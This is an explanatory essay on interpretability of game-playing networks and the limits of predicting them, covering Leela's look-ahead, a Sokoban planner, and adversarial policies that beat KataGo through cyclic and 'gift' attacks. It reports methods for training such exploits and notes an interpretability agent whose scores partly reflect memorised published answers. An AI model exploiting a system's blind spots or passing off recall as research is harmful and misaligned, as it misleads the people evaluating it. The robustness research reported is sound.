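Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they searched for positions where it would be most likely to. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, presumably relies on simple patterns, so they discarded puzzles in which it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50 per cent, because a network that misses the winning line need not represent it. The small network also had to give the opponent's first reply at least 50 per cent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

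They chose the altered positions for patching on a similar principle. Each alteration had to lower Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent while changing the small network's output as little as possible. An alteration that also changed the small network's output substantially would mainly test simple patterns.

The patching results for the whole set resemble those for the example. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Overwriting the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They compared this with the 61 squares that had no obvious role, which were all the squares except this one, the altered square and the landing square of the first move. The most influential of the 61 in each puzzle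 lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The second line of evidence concerns the attention heads, especially one labelled L12H12 after its layer and number. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's largest entry was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Zeroing that entry alone, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together usually had a much smaller effect.

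Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose entries match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. They took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. In the example, this would mean blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses the rook heads to compute what a rook would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

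The third line of evidence is a probe with the same form as an attention head. It gives every square y a score, which, leaving out a constant, is

score(y) = h_yᵀ UᵀV h₁

Here h_y denotes the activations on square y, h₁ denotes those on the landing square of the first move, and U and V are matrices that the researchers trained. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right in 92 per cent of puzzles not used to train it, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because the selected puzzles have forced lines that Leela finds. If the opponent had several good replies, nobody could predict the third move reliably.

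The probe, patching and ablation results together are strong evidence that the network uses information about the third move, at least in puzzles of this kind. But the selection favoured puzzles with sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection. In puzzles where the two squares differ, the effects are mostly weaker, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries of L12H12 has a larger effect than zeroing the one that stood out.

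Jenner and colleagues therefore identified parts of a mechanism rather than a complete algorithm. They did not explain how the network combines look-ahead with simpler patterns, or test whether it compares several lines of play. The network they studied had also learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network rather than from its own games.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied these methods to the same network and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The knight sacrifice on g6 is an example, because the pawn captures the knight there. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ.

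This sorting shows how much the mechanism depends on the position. L12H12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more, and in 123 puzzles no single head matters much. L12H12 also plays a larger role in lines that end in mate, while L12H17 is more active in longer lines that don't end in mate. An account of Leela's look-ahead based on L12H12 would therefore apply to only some of the puzzles.

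Cruz also studied longer lines and found that patching the landing square of the fifth move affects the choice of the first in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varies widely. In a set of 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, where the seventh move is the player's fourth, probes could still predict the seventh move's landing square better than on a random network. Their accuracy was low, however, so seven moves is probably close to the network's limit. The same patterns of landing squares had similar effects at moves one to three and at moves three to five, which suggests that the network learned something more general than a separate trick for each depth.

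In 609 positions with two roughly equally good lines, Cruz patched the squares of one line and measured the effect on the other. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This is good evidence that the network represents both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. Move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes one line less attractive raises the probability of the other, even if the network evaluates each line separately.

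Cruz concedes that these experiments can't establish whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not be sharp. A network with fifteen layers can't search indefinitely, and recognising a pattern that includes the consequences of a rook on h4 already involves some looking ahead. Knowing in which positions the mechanism works, and how strongly it affects the choice of move, is more useful for predicting Leela's play than deciding whether to call it planning.

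### Puzzles the network solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to turn each layer of Leela's network, from 0 to 14, into a chess player. They had these players compete and rated them on an Elo scale.

| Policy taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No layers | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2,268 |

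Play improves with almost every layer, but the answer to a particular puzzle can get worse. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move was the network's top choice in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. The network solved 23,601 others. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50 per cent once the moves before it were on the board, so in every forgotten puzzle the network could continue the winning line but failed to start it.

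Most of these puzzles call for aggressive play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and the correct first move is a check in 76.9 per cent. Nearly half of the winning lines end in mate. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network chooses a quiet move instead of the correct one. The network's two outputs conflict in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, because its value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose.

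A middle layer might have found the right move by luck, without any look-ahead. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed that the third move's landing square was unusually important in the middle and later layers. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate in two, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but look-ahead still operated and favoured the winning move. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network kept the solution until the feed-forward part of the last layer.

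To find out what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety. For each layer's policy they calculated the average change in a term that its moves would bring about:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and c(s) and c(s′) are the values of the term before and after the move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 10 points and another worsens it by 30. A layer that assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent has a Δc of 8 − 6 = 2. If the next layer assigns them 90 and 10 per cent, Δc rises to 9 − 3 = 6, so the second layer favours safer play. In Leela, the early and middle layers favour threats and attacks on the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favour protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

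They then tried to reverse this shift by steering the network. They calculated which direction in the activations after layer 13 increases the weight the final policy gives to the opponent's threats, and moved the activations the opposite way by half their typical size. The solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. The same change recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

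This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, particularly since random directions helped much less. But steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and by the published figures these make up a little under half of the 519 gains. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a general push towards aggression will solve some of them even where nothing was forgotten. Steering recovered far more of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, 62.4 per cent, which suggests that removing an override explains part of the gain. The 71.7 per cent figure cannot reflect any puzzles that steering would cause the network to fail, because the network had failed all 8,648 to begin with.

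In the revised paper, Sandmann and colleagues also test whether the fault lies in what the network was trained to imitate, by running the search used in self-play on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solution. The researchers think the network learned a preference that suits most positions in its training games and misapplies it in these rare ones. That fits the tournament results, where the final layer added about 600 Elo points. The full engine can still solve forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough, but it needs more search than it would with the policy from the layer before last.

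Finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do, because a move's final score depends on everything that contributes to it. If look-ahead adds 3 to the logit of a sacrifice and a preference for safety subtracts 4, the sacrifice's score falls by 1 even though the look-ahead worked correctly. Someone who had identified only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move. To predict the move correctly, they would need to know the size of every important contribution in that position, and Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the network implements its preference for safety. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the network never found the right one. AlphaGo's weak replies to Lee Sedol's move 78 leave open whether some layer of its policy network favoured a better reply.

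### A planner in Sokoban

Researchers have explained much more of a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a small grid of walls onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is convolutional, like AlphaGo's networks, but has a memory that carries activations from one move to the next. It usually runs three layers three times before each move. The network learns only from reward and has neither a built-in search nor a separate model of the rules.

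In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one of these networks. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets.

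In selected examples, the routes developed while the network was running. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Bush and colleagues also measured the plans in 1,000 games in which they made the player wait for five steps, and the predictions became more accurate during the wait. The plans became readable during training at about the time the network began to solve more levels when given extra time.

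To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short and a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They altered the activations along the short route to represent "never" and those at the start of the long route to represent its direction. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network then solved the level by the long route.

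| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Adding random vectors of similar size was much less effective in every case. The network acts on these plans. Redirecting a box was harder than redirecting the player.

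Bush and colleagues showed what the plans look like but not which weights produce them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a separately trained DRC in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one activation for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found 59 "path channels", in which a high activation usually means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. They could read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

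Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 5. The plan is to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. One set of weights detects the box and the target and activates a "push right" channel at squares 1 and 4. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, copy an activation to the neighbouring square. One version extends the route forwards from 1 to 2, and another extends it backwards from 4 to 3, which completes the route. Other kernels allow turns by passing activation to channels for other directions. These kernels are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

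Walls produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these too, so a route that runs into a wall is erased from its end backwards until another branch becomes stronger. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one soon dominates. When two boxes must cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels store the later push so that the two pushes don't suppress each other.

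Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. When they forced the activations at certain walls to be positive, the network planned a route straight through a wall. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10×10 grids to solve a 40×40 level. (For larger grids they had to replace the network's final output stage with a simpler one.) They probably could not have known to strengthen these kernels without understanding what the kernels do.

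The weights also explain why the network prefers short routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels do not record length at all, and a shorter route usually wins because its two halves meet sooner. They used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. An observer might easily assume that the network compares lengths, because each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points in training. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation, and point out that its internal measure of a good route differs from its training reward.

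This may be the fullest account of planning in any network trained by reinforcement learning, but it is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues found no meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. For the channels they did label, a simple model based on the labels only roughly reproduced the activations, with a correlation of 66.4 per cent for the channels that track boxes and 50.8 per cent for those that track the player. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the model leaves out alternative plans and gradual changes. They analysed one network in detail and found its main mechanisms in four others.

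Sokoban also makes the task easier than chess or Go would. There is no opponent, the player has four possible actions, and a plan is a path that researchers can draw on the board. In Go, a plan has to allow for the opponent's possible replies, and an engine such as KataGo adds thousands of simulations to the network's calculation. Researchers have done much less work of this kind on Go. In 2023, Haoxing Du applied the logit lens to the Go program Leela Zero, but Sandmann and colleagues note that this work only measured how far the intermediate outputs diverged.

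### One network at different skill levels

A description of a mechanism can also stop being accurate when the network's input changes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that receives a chess position and an Elo rating and imitates a human player of that strength. Its weights stay the same at every rating.

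Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the effect, which he calls the causal centre of mass, is

centre = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

For example, if removing heads changes the logit by 2 in layer 1, by 1 in layer 3 and by 1 in layer 7, the centre is (2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 7) / 4 = 3. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 points, the centre moved deeper at every step. It moved by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen together, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar forks by other pieces.

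Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, but by smaller amounts. The blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so greater confidence in a move cannot explain the shift. Difficulty doesn't explain it well either, because mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, and sacrifices shifted no more than the best other move in the same position. A second measurement, based on the logit lens, gave similar results for forks.

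A head that matters for a fork at one rating may therefore matter more or less at another. The study shows where attention heads have their effect but not what the deeper ones compute. It removes heads one at a time, so it can miss a function that several heads share. Maia-3 learned from human games, and it is still unclear whether a network trained by self-play would behave similarly.

### Could AI systems do this work?

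These studies required a lot of manual work. One member of Jenner's team first noticed L12H12 and guessed what it did, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of their network by hand. AI systems might take over some of this work. In research on language models, a circuit is the set of attention heads and feed-forward parts that together carry out a particular task. To analyse a circuit automatically, a system must find those parts and then explain what each one does. Several groups have automated the first step, beginning with Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023.

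In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the second step on circuits from six published analyses. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025, and gave it example prompts, the logit lens, activation patching and the attention patterns. For each part of a circuit, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its ideas. On average it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds. A second model, GPT-5, then judged which of the published human explanations the agent's explanation matched.

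The agent's explanations often matched the human ones, though not consistently. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well, so letting the agent design experiments brought no consistent gain on this measure. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A high score may therefore come from knowing the literature rather than from successful research.

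The human explanations were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word), but the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published description could therefore lose marks. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human answers. It tests whether parts with the same supposed function can replace one another.

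All six analyses concerned language models, the largest of them LLaMA-7B, so they give no direct evidence about chess or Go networks. Newer AI models may also do better than Claude Opus 4.1. Games have a practical advantage because a program can generate legal positions and check the correct move. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to choose their altered positions automatically. An agent could choose positions the same way and then propose what a head in Leela does. Researchers could test its proposal on positions that neither the agent nor any published paper had used.

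## Predicting behaviour from a record of success

Most people who use KataGo have never looked at its activations and trust its advice because it wins. A record of wins can justify some predictions without any explanation of how the program works, but predicting whether it will win its next game is different from predicting which move it will play in a given position, or in what kind of position it will fail. For several years, KataGo's users could predict the result of almost any game against a human and could foresee some of its moves, but they did not know that a certain shape of stones would make it lose to an amateur.

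### Predicting the winner but not the move

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site written largely by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this difficulty to predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win.

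The argument applies to people without computers, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes an exception for machine aid, such as a copy of the program. The argument also does not rule out predicting many individual moves. AlphaGo Zero's network preferred the move a professional had played in 49 per cent of positions, so a professional could presumably predict about half of the network's choices. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so even a perfect program would not surprise them.

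Confidence in the result does not come from adding up predictions of single moves. Suppose a chess player gives each of Deep Blue's legal moves a probability, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player expects the same of both programs on any one turn, but over a whole game she expects Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to lose. She expects this difference because she knows that Deep Blue chooses moves by an effective search for a win, which she can't express as probabilities for its next move.

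This knowledge also affects how she should react to a surprise. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, whereas if Deep Blue does, it has probably found something she missed, and her prospects are worse than she thought. Commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake would have done better to reason this way. But the reasoning works only where the program is stronger, so using it requires knowing where that is. AlphaGo's replies to Lee Sedol's move 78 also looked strange, and they were bad moves.

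### What sixty wins can show

Around New Year 2017, DeepMind entered a later version called AlphaGo Master in online games against many of the world's best players. It won all 60. To see how much this proves, suppose that Master had the same probability p of losing each game and that the games were independent. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which 60 straight wins would happen only one time in twenty:

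(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n wins and no losses, the bound is about 3/n, here 3/60, or 5 per cent. The true loss rate may be far lower. But if it had been 10 per cent, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been only 0.2 per cent, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 wins without a loss.

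The bound holds only for opponents drawn from the same population. Master's opponents were professionals who tried to win fast games by playing good Go, and none had a copy of the program to practise on.

A hypothetical example shows how much a change of opponents can matter. A program loses 97 per cent of the games in which its opponent uses a certain trick and never loses otherwise. If opponents stumble on the trick in one game out of 1,000, the program loses about 0.1 per cent of its games overall and has a 94 per cent chance of winning 60 in a row. That record is accurate for opponents who rarely use the trick, but the program will lose 97 per cent of its games against someone who learns the trick and uses it every time.

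### Training a program to beat KataGo

There were good reasons to expect that a strong Go program would have no such weakness. In self-play, a program trains entirely against an opponent that would exploit any flaw it could find. Idealised versions of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that results among very strong players of games like Go become consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C.

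Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training adversarial policies against KataGo. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent fail, rather than to play well in general.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. A Go program's tree search normally models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy network. This required being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

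An adversary trained only against a very strong opponent would learn very little, so the team made the opponent stronger in stages. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, the team switched it to a later version, and then to the latest version with more and more search.

The first successful adversary exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, any stones left on the board count as alive, even those that human players would agree are dead. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The team then stopped KataGo from passing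 while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The team repeated the training against the version protected from that flaw and found a second adversary, which wins by capturing stones rather than through what might seem a technicality.

### The cyclic attack

Players call the empty points beside a group of stones its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

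In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually form a closed ring. The adversary meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. A human player would notice the danger in time and either rescue the ring or capture something to break out. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

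The table shows how often the second adversary won as KataGo's search grew from none to 10 million visits (simulations) per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search, protected against the passing trick | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, protected | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unprotected | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, unprotected | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, unprotected | 50 | 72% |

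Without search, this KataGo network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. Search therefore reduces the weakness, but not enough to be a practical remedy. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58 to 83 per cent.

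The adversary plays Go badly. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. A single strength rating can't represent this cycle. If KataGo were rated 2,000 Elo points above the adversary, the standard formula would predict that the adversary wins about one game in 100,000. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't improve its results, which suggests that it depends more on a fixed plan than on deep calculation.

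Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without help from a computer during play. On the server KGS he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a lead big enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

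The trained adversary had played only KataGo, and it did less well against other programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook. These rates are low partly because its search predicted KataGo's moves even when the opponent played differently. Still, any wins against such programs are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Pelrine did much better because he understood the idea and could adapt it.

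KataGo's own win estimate would warn a user of trouble too late. It stays above 99 per cent for most of a typical game and often collapses just one move before the opponent captures its ring of stones. By comparison, AlphaGo overestimated its chances for only about nine moves after move 78.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left a gap. KataGo's activations were fairly similar in both positions up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. The same channels also changed when later training taught KataGo to handle cyclic positions better. These channels are evidently involved in the flaw, but the comparison does not show what they compute.

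### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network trained this way, even when the network used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about half as long again, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

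Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether better defences would hold. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because the attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are far stronger than people, and avoiding the attack is simple enough to explain to a novice.

They first tested the developers' own defence, using KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Both had more than twice as much training on cyclic positions as the one Wang and colleagues had tested. For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each version of KataGo learned to resist the latest attack before the next adversary looked for a new one. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points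 first and needs many layers to connect distant ones, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. A transformer can connect distant points in any layer.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
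| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often made KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The attack on the May 2024 network did better against the same amount of search, even though the developers had added positions from the previous attacks to KataGo's training.

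The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the adversary capture two of its stones and needs to take one back immediately, but superko forbids that capture. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively captured survives. KataGo makes this mistake although its input marks the moves that superko forbids. A plausible explanation is that the rule changes the best move in very few positions, so training did little to teach the network to account for it.

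The nine-round defence also had a misleading record of success. With a little search, the final version nearly always beat every adversary from the first eight rounds. A separately trained adversary then beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, although training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. People find the new rings similar to the old ones and no harder to deal with. The network had apparently learned to recognise the rings it had met rather than the general danger of a ring.

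The vision transformer lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never played against a similar program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. They suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. A program doesn't learn to defend a ring if its opponent never attacks one. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

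Defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took eighteen times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program trained on a large enough variety of attacks might become fully robust. Faster ways of finding attacks would also help defenders, who could use them before releasing the program.

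### KataGo in 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest version of KataGo with a thorough published test of this kind. The developers have kept training KataGo since, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole procedure on a current network. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

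In May 2026, KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers. By early August, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the project had released transformer networks that made the company's game analysis much stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. AI Sensei sells that analysis, and a general gain in strength is little evidence of resistance to cyclic attacks, since strong programs were the ones that lost to them. The experiment with the vision transformer is a reason not to expect the new design alone to fix the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more hopeful result, in which a network that mixes residual and transformer blocks resisted the cyclic adversary better than a purely residual one. But resisting an existing adversary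 is the easier test, and earlier defences also passed it.

People can also beat KataGo without any known trick if they get a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The record of programs against humans had led nearly everyone to underrate him. Before the match, many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and some analysts thought that a human might need six stones. Shin had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026).

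AI analysis of the deciding game gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning from the start, because of the two stones. A program like KataGo learns to estimate winning chances from games between equally strong copies of itself, so the 99 per cent applies to a game between players of about equal strength, whereas Shin's forecast of 10 per cent was for a game against KataGo. Neither figure had been tested as a forecast for games between Shin and KataGo, because there had been so few.

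Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was its perfection, since it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. That fits its search, which evaluates moves as if the opponent would reply as well as KataGo itself, so a risky move that only a human would answer wrongly gets a poor evaluation. Shin played quietly for territory in the last game, so there is no sign that he used a cyclic attack. However, he had studied KataGo for months, while AlphaGo Master's opponents could not study Master that way. He warned that he couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are far too few to show whether he could.

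### Would understanding the network have revealed the flaw?

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer David Wu, who posts as lightvector, suggests that the error arises because such networks learn to judge a group by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes until they reach each end. On a ring, the walk never reaches an end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly.

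In an invented example, KataGo's ring has 7 liberties and the group surrounding it has 10. Each side fills one of the other's liberties per turn, so the ring will run out first. If the network's count goes round the ring twice, it reaches 14, so the network rates the ring as easily winning the race and does not defend it. On a group with two ends, the same procedure gives the correct answer. Wu estimates that it works in more than 99.9 per cent of positions in ordinary games, and that rings often survive anyway, so training hardly ever corrects it.

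Programmers would recognise this as a standard mistake. A program that explores a set of connected points has to mark the ones it has visited, or it may go in circles. If someone had extracted the rule from KataGo's weights and written it as a short program, a competent reader would probably have asked what happens on a ring, which could have revealed the flaw in advance.

But Wu inferred this rule from the program's mistakes, and nobody has yet shown that the network contains it. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter objected that KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group, so double counting can't fully explain its failures. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails only when the group forms a large ring. His argument shows that the ring matters, but a rule other than double counting could also fail on rings. A comment on *Inside the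 mind of a superhuman Go model* adds that miscounting liberties may affect different networks differently. A group with two or more eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, whereas even a very large number of liberties may not save a group if all its neighbours are permanently safe. Training games contain few groups with that many liberties, so they don't determine how a network will treat them.

The channels found in layer 26 would be a natural place to test Wu's theory. If some of them hold a liberty count, their values should grow as the ring gains liberties and exceed the true number only when the ring closes. Researchers could then lower the count artificially and see whether KataGo starts to defend the ring. Even so, they would be explaining a flaw they already knew about, because they had learned from the adversary's play which positions to compare.

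Ordinary testing had also come close to finding the attack. Wu writes that he had checked ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that they had great trouble with cyclic groups. He knew that such programs misjudge this type of position, but not that an opponent could steer a game into one nearly every time. A researcher who had found the faulty rule in the weights would still have had to establish that. Finding a mechanism that works doesn't settle how a network will behave either. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead worked but the network still chose the wrong move.

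Understanding how KataGo counts liberties would not have helped with the gift attack, which involves a different rule. To rule out all such failures, researchers would have to understand everything in the network that can affect a move. They found both flaws by training adversaries, which requires no such understanding, but this method can't prove that there are no other flaws.

A more general hypothesis is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis point out that the small overlaps between features do little harm in normal inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with a feature that stands for "this group is safe". If an attacker activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2, the false signal is 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as strong as if the group were safe.

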